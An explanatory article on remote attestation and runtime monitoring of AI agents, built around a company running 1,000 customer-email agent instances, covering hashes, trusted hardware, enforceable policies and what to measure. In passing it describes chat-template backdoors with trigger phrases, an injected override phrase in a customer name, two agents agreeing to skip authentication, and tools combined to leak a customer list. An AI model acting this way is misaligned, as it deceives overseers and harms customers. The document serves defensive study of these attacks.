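# Attesting that running AI agents operate under required safety constraints

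## What a supervisor needs to know about a running agent

Attestation is a computer security technique in which a machine produces signed evidence about the software it is running, so that someone who cannot inspect the machine can still check it. Engineers developed it for ordinary devices and servers, and have only recently applied it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives text, chooses an action such as searching a database or sending an email, receives the result, and continues until the task ends. An organisation may run hundreds or thousands of copies of one agent, supervised by a person or, more often, by another program. The supervisor needs to know whether each copy is running the model, instructions, tools and filters that the organisation approved.

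"Attestation" also has a looser meaning in AI governance, where an attestation can be a document that records the approved use of a model. Such a document may be honest and useful, but someone can sign it without measuring a running machine. RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* includes both senses.

Take a company that uses an agent to answer customers' email and runs 1,000 copies of it. Each running copy, with its own memory, credentials and task, is an agent instance. The company sets six requirements:

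- R1: the instance runs the approved model.
- R2: it runs with the approved system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any customer's message.
- R3: it can use only the listed tools.
- R4: it can reach only two network addresses, those of the mail server and the order database.
- R5: every outgoing message passes through a filter.
- R6: the instance does not mislead customers.

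The company wants all six to hold at every moment an instance runs, which makes them safety invariants.

### What an instance consists of

Each instance is built around a model, a large file of numbers (the weights) produced by training. On its own, the model answers once and stops. The harness turns it into an agent. This is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and applies limits. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness".

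Suppose a customer writes to ask where her parcel is. The harness assembles the model's input from the system prompt, her message and any record of her earlier complaints in the instance's memory. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to look up her order in the database. The harness checks the request against the instance's permissions, runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which drafts a reply. A guardrail, which R5 requires, checks the reply before it goes out. Guardrails are programs outside the model that check inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Some harnesses also use ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to the model, such as refunds, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists such code among the harness's parts.

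*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and separates the sandbox from permissions, which a product description might lump together as "security". A sandbox sets the technical boundary around the instance, such as R4's two addresses. Permissions determine what the instance may do inside that boundary without asking. An intact sandbox would not stop an instance from deleting every order in a database it may legitimately reach. The paper also distinguishes instructions from controls. The system prompt can include an instruction never to promise a refund, but the model may not follow it, whereas a check in the harness runs whatever the model produces.

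A supervisor who knows only which model an agent uses knows rather little about how the agent will behave, because the harness has large effects on what a given model does. Gertler and colleagues report that, on 169 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the model held fixed. They also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, but that test had only 50 tasks and did not equalise computing effort. OpenAI reported that, in a preliminary evaluation, its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, though that figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation.

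### Why two copies differ

Copies of the same agent differ partly by design. Each copy has its own memory, so one that has spent a week with angry customers gives its model different text than one that started this morning. Copies that can edit their own tools or settings may become even more different during a run.

Other differences arise by accident. In August 2025 Anthropic sent some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. A user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the drop in quality. At those rates, 8 of the 1,000 email instances would have been on the wrong servers at first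 and 160 at the peak, all under the correct model name.

In a later episode, Anthropic changed the product around the model but not the model weights. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), it made three such changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, between March and April 2026. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another, on 16 April, added a system-prompt instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic withdrew four days later because, together with other prompt changes, it had reduced the quality of the code. The three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The kind of check R2 requires would have immediately distinguished the old prompt from the new one, but it could not have shown which was worse.

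Outside customers see less than the operator does. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names over two months. With each answer they recorded the "system fingerprint", a label OpenAI supplied to identify the configuration behind the answer. Across 69,600 observations, each model name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. Names with a fixed date were somewhat more stable than their undated counterparts, but even the most stable, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37 fingerprints. The count is good evidence that the serving set-up kept changing but weak evidence that behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers.

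### The parties to an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, supplied the usual vocabulary in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The document names the roles and the messages that pass between them, but does not specify data formats or protocols.

| Term | Meaning | In the email example |
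|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system that produces evidence about itself | The server on which an instance runs |
| Evidence | The signed statement of measurements that the attester sends | Hashes of the model, system prompt and tool list |
| Reference value | The approved measurement with which the verifier compares evidence | The hash of the system prompt that the company approved |
| Endorsement | A statement, often from a manufacturer, that vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker's certificate |
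| Verifier | The system that checks evidence and gives a verdict | The company's checking service |
| Relying party | Whoever acts on the verdict | The service that grants access to the mail server |

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two environments within the attester: the one being measured, and the one that takes the measurements and holds the signing key. Isolating them from each other prevents the measured software from forging evidence about itself. An agent's ordinary activity log usually lacks that isolation, since the software that runs the agent also writes and signs the log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the problem as "the witness is also the suspect". A signature on such a log proves that the software held a certain key, but not what the software was.

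Login credentials also don't show how an agent is configured. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an agent that presents valid identity documents while running a compromised model. The supervisor of the email agents therefore needs to know both the identity and the configuration of each agent.

### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. A measurement is a hash of a component. It lets the verifier compare 64 characters instead of needing the whole file of weights. Any change to the component makes the comparison fail, whether it is a corrected typo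 in the system prompt or sabotage.

To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. The signature alone doesn't show whose key it is, so another party signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to, for example, a particular processor. That party's key may need its own certificate, and so on, until the chain reaches a key that the verifier has already decided to trust. This key, called the trust anchor, often belongs to the hardware maker or cloud provider.

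The private key must be stored where the measured software cannot reach it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can sign statements about the code inside it. RAND describes TEEs that keep their data encrypted in memory, which protects code and data even if an attacker controls the operating system. When a program loads, the TEE records the program's hash, and the platform signs that hash with a key the program cannot extract. The isolation has weaknesses, and the verifier also depends on the processor, its firmware and the signing service. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the evidence to be reliable.

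This machinery is sometimes unnecessary. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) presents a simulation in which a monitor checks the model, the listed tools and the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt just before each agent runs, and refuses to proceed on any mismatch. These checks are a small-scale version of R1 to R3, and they need no signatures because the same process measures and checks. The email company cannot use this arrangement because its supervisor is on a different machine from the instances, and an intruder on one of their servers could send the expected hashes.

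### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose instance 614 has just started and asks for access to the mail server. The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates an unpredictable random number *N*, called a nonce, and sends it to the server that runs instance 614.
2. The TEE collects the measurements *m₁, …, mₙ* of the model, system prompt, tool list and other components. It signs them together with the nonce under its key *k*, which gives the evidence *E* = Sign*ₖ*(*m₁, …, mₙ, N*).
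3. The verifier follows the certificate chain for *k* up to its trust anchor and checks the signature. It confirms that *N* is the number it has just sent, then compares each *mᵢ* with the reference value *rᵢ*.
4. The verifier sends its verdict to the relying party, which grants or refuses access.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes one source for the reference values. A public grant-making agency signs a list of approved hashes for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them, then puts the list in a public log so that the agency can't quietly redefine the approved configuration later. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes measuring the agent's code, models and other components separately, so that the system has to measure only what is new. Separate measurements also let a supervisor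 see which part of instance 614 is wrong.

Sokolov ran a small version of the exchange on a software imitation of a trusted platform module, a security chip that stores measurements. A good configuration with a fresh nonce produced the verdict "Attested". When he altered the model measurement, the signature remained valid but the comparison failed, and the verdict was "Contested". When he replayed old evidence against a new nonce, the verdict was "Expired". The experiment shows that the protocol's logic works, but it did not test the protection that real hardware gives. The "model measurement" was also a stand-in value, not a hash of actual weights.

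The nonce establishes only that the TEE signed the evidence after the verifier sent the number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements inside may be much older, for example from when the machine started. The configuration may also change immediately after the signature. A favourable verdict means only that the evidence met the verifier's policy, and somebody at the email company has to decide what that policy counts as a good state.

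### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who hear that an instance "passed attestation" may assume more than the exchange established. The phrase could mean at least four different things.

*The machine loaded this configuration.* This is the claim the exchange above supports. It is a configuration claim, meaning one about the components and settings an instance runs with, and it bears directly on R1, R2 and R3. It covers only the components that the TEE measured, as they were at the time of measurement.

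Evidence that *this code ran on this input* has to include the particular message and reply. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) placed a guardrail inside a TEE and had it add a hash of the input *x* and the response *r*, *d* = Hash(*x, r*), to the signed statement. A customer can then check that this reply to this question went through that guardrail, which is close to what R5 requires. In their tests, the check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 100 changes to a response. However, their measurement leaves out the developer's agent, which stays private, so the same proof would not help meet R1 or R2. The proof also doesn't show that the guardrail classified content correctly. The content filter they used recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test data.

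Sokolov notes that models commonly pick their words partly by chance, so an auditor who reruns the same input may get a different answer. The signed evidence can tie one answer to one measured state without showing that the model would give that answer again.

*The instance has behaved so far.* This behaviour claim about the past rests on observation of what the instance did. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for high-performance computing clusters that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within constraints that follow from its authorised job. AEGIS also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. For the email company, this could expose a pattern across many instances that looks harmless in any one of them. The claim depends on an accurate and complete record, and Gertler and colleagues warn that even a log in protected storage may have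 missed events, or may list an action that differs from the one the system carried out.

A signature cannot cover an email that the instance has not yet written, so a claim that the instance will behave has to rest on tests of its configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis show that such an argument needs two premises. Someone must have evaluated a configuration and found that it had the desired property, and the system now in use must be that configuration. Attestation can supply the second premise, which is often missing, judging by the changing fingerprints. The first comes from evaluation and may be wrong even if the signatures are sound. Even with both premises, the supervisor still has to infer from the test cases how the instance will treat customers nobody anticipated.

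R6 falls mostly under this last heading. The company can hash a prompt that tells the model to be honest, and it can search past replies for false statements, but it has no reference value for honesty. It could also ask each instance whether it misleads customers, but the answer would be a self-report from the model whose conduct is in doubt.

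## Stating the requirements in a form that can be checked

The email company wrote R1 to R6 in ordinary English, but a verifier can compare only what a program can compute, so someone has to decide which check would settle each requirement before any measuring starts. Comparing a hash can settle a requirement about what an instance consists of. Code outside the model can enforce a requirement about what an instance does, provided it checks every relevant action before the action takes effect. Neither method settles requirements about the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave across situations.

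| Requirement | Kind of check | Checkable form |
|---|---|---|
| R1: approved model | Hash comparison | The hash of the weights equals the reference value |
| R2: approved system prompt | Hash comparison | The hash of the prompt equals the reference value |
| R3: only the listed tools | Hash comparison and enforcement at each action | The hash of the tool list equals the reference value, and the harness refuses calls to any other tool |
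| R4: only two network addresses | Enforcement at each action | The sandbox refuses a connection to any other address |
| R5: every outgoing message passes through a filter | Enforcement at each action | The harness sends nothing that the filter has not cleared |
| R6: does not mislead customers | Disposition | No complete form; tests and narrower rules give partial evidence |

R1 and R2 are easy to check because each requires a file to be the approved one. R3 is harder because the word "only" requires the harness to refuse every request the model makes for a tool outside the list, and the hash of the list shows just which list the harness loaded. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a simpler arrangement, in which the agent receives its tools when it starts and keeps the same set for the whole session. The initial measurement can then cover every tool. This would guarantee that nobody had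 altered the tools since an approver signed them, and that the session had no others. It would not show that the tools suit the task, or that their code was sound when the approver signed it.

R4 and R5 depend on code that acts during the run, so a hash alone cannot show that they hold. The verifier can still check the hashes of the sandbox and the filter. A matching hash shows that instance 614 runs the approved sandbox, but R4 holds only if that sandbox's code is correct.

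If the company wrote R4 into the system prompt instead, the check for R2 would cover it, but that check would prove only that the model had received the instruction. *Who Governs the Machine?* cites an experiment with two agents whose policy required them to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction. The experimenters thought the models had treated the policy as negotiable.

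R6 has no checkable form, but the company can derive some checkable rules from it. For example, the harness could block any email that gives a delivery date different from the one in the order database. Rules like this would catch some false statements, but would miss a reply that gives a wrong overall impression even though every sentence in it is true.

### What a monitor can enforce

There is a theory behind this sorting. It treats a run of a program as a sequence of actions, called a trace, and a policy as the set *P* of acceptable traces. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definition of a safety property in the 1980s, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, restate it. *P* is a safety property if, for every trace σ,

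σ ∉ *P* ⟹ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*,

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* actions of σ. In words, any run that breaks the policy does so by some definite point, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not mean that the policy prevents harm.

R4 is a safety property because a connection to a third address violates it permanently. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because a reply could always arrive later and so no finite part of the run can prove a violation.

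*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. This is because such a monitor evaluates each run separately, has no information about the future, and must reject a run after finitely many steps if it rejects it at all.

There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. "Every customer gets a reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation is clear once 24 hours have passed without a reply. But halting the instance doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Basin and colleagues therefore separate actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. In one of their examples, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block a login.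 It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units. By the same reasoning, the email company's harness can block refunds for an hour after a failed identity check, but it cannot guarantee a reply within 24 hours.

Confidentiality is difficult to check for a different reason. Suppose the company wanted no reply to reveal anything about other customers. Whether a reply does so depends partly on what the instance would have written if those customers' data had been different, which can't be determined from one run. Schneider notes that monitors handle such cases by enforcing a stricter policy that implies the desired one. For example, the harness could deny the instance every record except the current customer's. But a stricter policy can also block harmless work, and in the extreme case it permits nothing. An instance that never sends an email complies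 with R4 and R5, so the company needs to test separately whether its agents still do their job.

### How a monitor works on an agent

The natural place to monitor an AI agent is between the model and its tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. When the agent proposes a tool call *t* while the system is in state *s*, the monitor suspends the call and computes the state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) that the call would produce. The monitor lets the call proceed only if the policy allows *s′*.

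The monitor may need to record past events. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It starts in a state that permits both reading and sending, and moves to a state that forbids sending once the program reads a file. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) let users write richer rules about past events in Datalog, a logic programming language, and check each agent action against them.

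Schneider's results apply here only if the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop the program, and is isolated from it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) sets a similar condition for AI systems, where safeguards can suppress only events that the system controls and can base decisions only on what they observe. If an instance can open a network connection without going through the sandbox, the sandbox does not enforce R4, even if the hash matches.

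Agents also raise a problem that a file-reading rule does not. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

- it may not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day;
- it may not send anything after the user revokes its access;
- it may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

Ordinary code can check the spending cap exactly. It keeps a running total for each recipient and refuses a transfer of *v* unless total + *v* ≤ cap. To check revocation, it only has to store a flag. But no simple test identifies "personal data", so that rule needs a judge, typically another model, and that judge makes mistakes.

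Ray describes the judge by two error rates. The miss rate β is the share of violations it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. For a given miss rate, the false-block rate has a minimum that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat, although a judge with more information sometimes can. Ray also warns that error rates measured on recorded runs may not carry over to live use, because a blocked agent may try something else.

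The company should therefore keep R5 worded as "Every outgoing message passes through the filter," because the harness can enforce that rule without exception. It could not do the same for "No outgoing message contains unsafe content." But an instance using the content filter that Jin and colleagues tested could satisfy R5 while letting through nearly half of unsafe messages, so the company should also set a separate limit on the filter's error rates.

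### What code can prove in advance

A monitor checks only an instance's next action, so it doesn't need to predict what the instance will do. Predicting that from the code alone would run into Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

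No procedure can always determine whether a program will ever output a customer's home address. Suppose a procedure *D* could. Take any program *Q*, and write a new program that runs *Q*, discards its output, and then prints the address. The new program prints the address if and only if *Q* finishes, so we could use *D* to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

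The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that it obeys a policy, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is correct, that policy needs no monitor. The part of a harness that enforces R4 is a reasonable candidate for such a proof, since it is ordinary code with a precise job. An analysis tool can also answer "unknown" for hard cases without contradicting the theorem.

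The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which real machines don't have. A system with *n* bits of memory has at most 2*ⁿ* states, so a checker could in principle examine them all. A language model with fixed weights and a limited input length is finite too. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

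R6 is hard to check mainly because there are far too many inputs to search and nobody has a definition of "mislead" that a program could apply to each reply. Even a checker with unlimited time would need that definition. Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as the reason nobody can certify an AI system's behaviour, is not the main obstacle here.

### Attesting properties instead of hashes

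A hash certifies which program is running, but a verifier cares about how the program behaves. The people who developed attestation for ordinary computers noticed this problem early on, and Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) complained about it in *Semantic Remote Attestation*. Hashes also make updates hard to manage. If users may install any subset of ten patches, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, before counting the order of installation. The verifier's list of approved software grows quickly and is usually out of date, and users may put off a security patch because installing it would make them fail the check.

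Their alternative was a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that runs the application and can inspect it. The verifier asks the virtual machine to check a property, and may send its own code for the check. The virtual machine runs the check and signs the result. Two different programs can pass if they have the property, and the verifier can repeat the check while a program is running.

Haldar and colleagues built a prototype by modifying Java's virtual machine. In one test, the prototype monitored a file-sharing program's outgoing messages to check that the program gave its own network address when announcing itself and had any file it advertised. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. In a second test, a server distributing work in a search for large prime numbers used the virtual machine to test each client's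 speed and arithmetic accuracy. The server could then give each client suitable work, whichever version of the client software it ran.

The verifier still had to trust the virtual machine, its standard libraries and the operating system, and it checked these by hash. The prototype's chain of certificates began with the operating system because the researchers had no trusted hardware. The method therefore still used hashes, but only for a smaller layer that changes less often and checks the rest. An agent's harness can serve as this layer if the company keeps the enforcing code small and separate from the parts that developers edit every week.

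Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, worried that content providers would use hashes to exclude Linux or other less common software, and that a detailed report of a machine's configuration would help attackers. They proposed instead that a third party examine a configuration *S* and sign a certificate that *S* has property *P*. The machine then proves that it runs some certified configuration, and in several versions of the scheme the verifier learns nothing more about which one.

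This moves the difficult judgement to the third party, which both the machine's owner and the verifier must trust. Sadeghi and Stüble considered an ideal device that would work out the properties itself, but thought it difficult, if not impossible, to build. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) later gave a concrete protocol with a security proof. The proof covers the cryptography, not whether the third party assessed the configuration correctly.

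Chen and colleagues list three ways to establish a property, which differ in what the verifier must trust. In code control, a program forces the software to behave as required, and the verifier must trust that program and the policy it was given. In code analysis, an analyser derives the property from the software, and the verifier must trust the analyser. In delegation, the verifier relies on a third party's certificate. The email company could use code control for R4 and R5, and code analysis to check the enforcing code. For R6 it can only use delegation, with an evaluator testing the agent and signing the results.

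### Missing requirements and unsafe combinations

A verifier can check every requirement correctly and still approve a dangerous instance, because the list of requirements may be wrong. The simplest fault is an omission. R1 to R6 do not cover deleting orders, issuing refunds or reading payment details. If an approved tool can do these things, an instance can use it to do them without violating any of the six requirements.

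Requirements can also omit cases because their definitions are too narrow. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including obscure ones. Suppose the order database automatically texts a customer whenever someone edits the delivery notes. An instance could then text customers by editing those notes. If the harness treats only emails as outgoing messages, R5's filter won't check the text message, though the company surely meant R5 to cover it.

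Schneider recommends looking for such gaps by deriving consequences from the formal rule, testing it on scenarios, or building a prototype. It also helps to list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. The company learns of a missing permission when an instance fails at some task and somebody complains, but nothing reveals a missing prohibition until an instance does the forbidden thing. *Attestation is All You Need* uses lists of permitted behaviour for a similar reason, and checks agents against them during a run. One of its options is to have a language model infer the list from a task description, but somebody still needs to check that list for gaps.

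A second fault arises when every component is acceptable but the combination isn't. *Who Governs the Machine?* calls this the composition problem, and gives the example of an agent that combines individually legitimate tools to steal data. The email company has approved one tool that reads the order database and another that sends email. An instance can use them together to send the customer list to a stranger without contacting any address outside R4's list, because the message leaves through the approved mail server.

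This is compatible with Schneider's result that if one monitor enforces R4 and another enforces R5, running both enforces both, because a monitor only removes possible runs, whereas a tool adds them. A harmless reading tool and a harmless sending tool together make possible a run in which the agent reads and then sends, which nobody reviewing either tool alone had reason to consider.

Reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 tools have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. The company can reduce the work by approving one complete tool set for each job, with one reference value for the whole set, and by adding a rule that applies across tools. For example, after an instance reads a customer's record, the harness could permit email only to that customer. This is a small variation on Schneider's rule about files and messages, so a monitor can enforce it. *Who Governs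 the Machine?* proposes, as a direction for research, scoring the risk of each combination of tools and data during a session, but does not show that this works at scale.

### Setting and changing the reference values

Reference values for one instance come from several parties. The model's developer can supply the hash of the weights, the chip maker can supply the hashes of its firmware, and the company computes the values for its own system prompt and tool list. Someone at the company other than the engineer who edits the prompt should then decide which values the verifier will accept. If one engineer can both change the prompt and add its hash to the approved list, a successful check of R2 doesn't show that anyone else approved the change.

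The list also has to allow for updates. The company cannot restart 1,000 instances at once, so two versions of the prompt will run side by side for a while. An orderly change from prompt P1 to prompt P2 could go as follows.

1. The company tests P2 and adds its hash to the approved list, leaving P1 on it.
2. It restarts the instances in batches with P2, while the verifier accepts both.
3. At a fixed deadline it removes P1. Any instance still using P1 fails its next check and loses access to the mail server.

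Checking each component against a separate list can fail when several components change at once. Suppose the company is also replacing model M1 with model M2, and has tested M1 with P1 and M2 with P2. If the verifier keeps separate lists of approved models and prompts, it will also accept M1 with P2 and M2 with P1, which nobody has tested. This is the composition problem again, and the remedy is to approve whole configurations, so that the verifier accepts only the pairs (M1, P1) and (M2, P2).

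Updates can also lock an instance out of its own data. Some security chips release a stored key only to a machine in a specified configuration, so installing a patch may make the key unavailable. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest letting the old configuration transfer the key to the new one if both are certified to have the same required property. The instance then keeps access to its data, and an unapproved version still can't obtain the key.

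Removing an approved value is more urgent than adding one. An intruder who cannot forge evidence may still be able to reinstall an old version with a known flaw, and the verifier would accept that version's genuine evidence for as long as the old hash remained approved. Haldar and colleagues note that checking a list of withdrawn certificates at intervals leaves a gap between withdrawal and refusal, while checking it at every attestation is slow. Short-lived certificates limit the gap but don't close it, and Sadeghi and Stüble found them unsatisfying for that purpose. If certificates last 24 hours, a verifier that relies on expiry alone could accept the flawed version for up to a day after the company withdrew its approval.

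## Measuring the model, the instructions and the tools

Reference values protect only the components that someone chose to measure. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open-weight models. The researchers hashed six components of each deployment: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the document retrieval, the supporting software and the code that edits the output. When they altered one of these, only that component's hash failed to match. They then changed a setting they had not hashed, the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. A third of the outputs changed, but every hash still matched.

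In the same study, a reworded system prompt and a minor update to a software library each caused a mismatch, although the agent's decisions did not change on any of the 120 test tasks. Someone therefore has to review each mismatch.

Checking the outputs was a poor substitute for hashing. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, accepted 94.1% of outputs from the altered deployments, compared with 99.7% from the unaltered ones, because most alterations left most answers correct.

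For the email agents, a full list of measurements might look like this. The frequencies are illustrative.

| Component | What to hash | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the chat template | Every few months, with a new model |
| Adapters | Each adapter file | With each round of fine-tuning |
| System prompt | The text, in a standard format | Weekly |
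| Tools | Code, descriptions and settings | With each release, or during a session |
| Harness | Code, library versions and model settings | With each release |
| Guardrails | Rules, thresholds and any model they use | Whenever someone adjusts the filter |
| Memory | The stored entries | During every task |
| Retrieved documents | A snapshot of the collection, or each document | Daily, or with every request |

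### Weights, adapters and chat templates

Weights are simple to measure because they stay the same while the model runs, but the files are large. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. A processor that hashes 1 GB a second would need more than two minutes to hash it. To save time, the server can split the file into blocks, hash them in parallel and then hash the list of results, which produces a final value that still depends on every byte.

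A hash identifies a file, and one model can exist as several files. Operators often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the hash, so the company needs a reference value for each version it has tested. A matching hash does not show how the developer trained the model. If training left a hidden fault, every exact copy has the same fault and still passes the hash check.

Many companies customise a model with an adapter, a small file of adjustments that the server applies to the weights. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the server replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are smaller matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*. The adapter can change how the model behaves without changing the hash of the original weight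 file, so the company has to measure adapters too, as the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* does.

The chat template is easier to overlook. This short program, often packaged with the weights, arranges the system prompt and messages into the format the model learned in training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only this program. The models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when a chosen phrase appeared in the input, with no measurable loss otherwise. Su and colleagues ran a similar test with the template missing from their list of hashes. Every hash matched, yet the agent gave harmful outputs on 86% of the test inputs that contained the trigger.

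### The system prompt

A system prompt is short enough to hash in microseconds. Deciding which version to hash is harder, because a harness often fills in details such as the date or the customer's name. Su and colleagues recommend hashing the resolved prompt, which includes these details. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes measuring the prompt template before the harness fills it in.

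If the email company hashes the resolved prompt, including the date changes the hash every midnight, and including the customer's name means nobody can approve the hash in advance. The template's hash is stable but doesn't cover the inserted text, so a customer who registers under the name "Ignore the refund rules" would get that phrase into the system prompt without causing a mismatch. The simplest solution is to keep variable text out of the system prompt and pass it to the model in a separate message, so that the resolved prompt and the template are identical.

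Listing the same settings in a different order would also cause a mismatch, so Su and colleagues converted each component to a standard format before hashing it.

Some developers already check prompts this way when they install them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an installer that recomputes the hash of each agent definition it downloads and stops if the hash is wrong. The installer also keeps a local record of what it installed and stamps it with a secret key. But by default, any program running under the same user account can read the key and forge the stamp, so it catches accidents and careless edits but not a determined intruder.

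### Tools and their descriptions

To the model, a tool consists of a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The company has to measure this information as well as the separate code that runs the tool. Suppose someone changes the description of the order lookup from "use for the current customer" to "use for any customer". The code and its hash stay the same, but the model may start to make different requests.

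A company can't hash the code of a tool that runs on another company's server. If the email company uses a courier's tracking service, for example, it can hash the description that the courier supplies and the address that the harness calls, but the courier can change the program behind that address at any time. Even when the email company runs a tool itself, the hash of the code doesn't cover the data the tool returns.

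Tool lists can also change during a session. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 30 October 2026 the company began letting customers update the tools of a running session in its Agents API, a service in which OpenAI runs the harness. An update replaces the whole list, and some tools change as early as the next model call, so a measurement from the start of the session may be out of date within seconds. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent in a trusted execution environment can still acquire tools without anyone noticing, and proposes putting a hash of the agent's tool list in its certificate. An agent with an extra tool would then no longer match its certificate, but detecting the mismatch would require a check after each change.

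### The harness and the guardrails

Engineers usually package a harness as a container image, which bundles the program with its libraries and already has a hash. Settings stored outside the image, such as the temperature, the reasoning effort and the maximum reply length, must be measured separately.

A hash of the settings file covers only the settings it contains. Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read, so a harness compacts them, for example by replacing older messages with a summary. In the same October update, OpenAI changed its hosted harness to do this in the background by default. A customer who had never specified this setting got the new behaviour, but its settings file stayed the same, so its hash did too. Customers can reduce this risk by writing every available setting into the file, including those they would leave at the default.

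A guardrail's behavior may depend on a single number. Suppose the email filter gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. If an engineer raises the threshold to 0.99, the filter will let through most of what it used to block, with no change to its code. The measurement for R5 therefore has to include the threshold, the list of blocked terms and the weights of any model that computes the score. If all of these match, the filter is the one the company approved, with whatever error rate it had in testing.

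### Memory and retrieved documents

The memories of the 1,000 email instances legitimately diverge as they work, so nobody can set a reference value for an instance's memory in advance. Su and colleagues do not include memory among their six components.

A hash can still show whether anyone has tampered with stored memory. Each time the instance writes an entry *eᵢ*, the harness computes *hᵢ* = Hash(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*), which depends on the new entry and all earlier ones. If the latest value is stored out of an intruder's reach, the verifier can recompute the chain when instance 614 restarts and detect any edit or deletion. This check does not show whether the entries were true or harmless when they were written. If a customer persuaded the instance to record that she is entitled to free delivery for life, that entry would pass the check.

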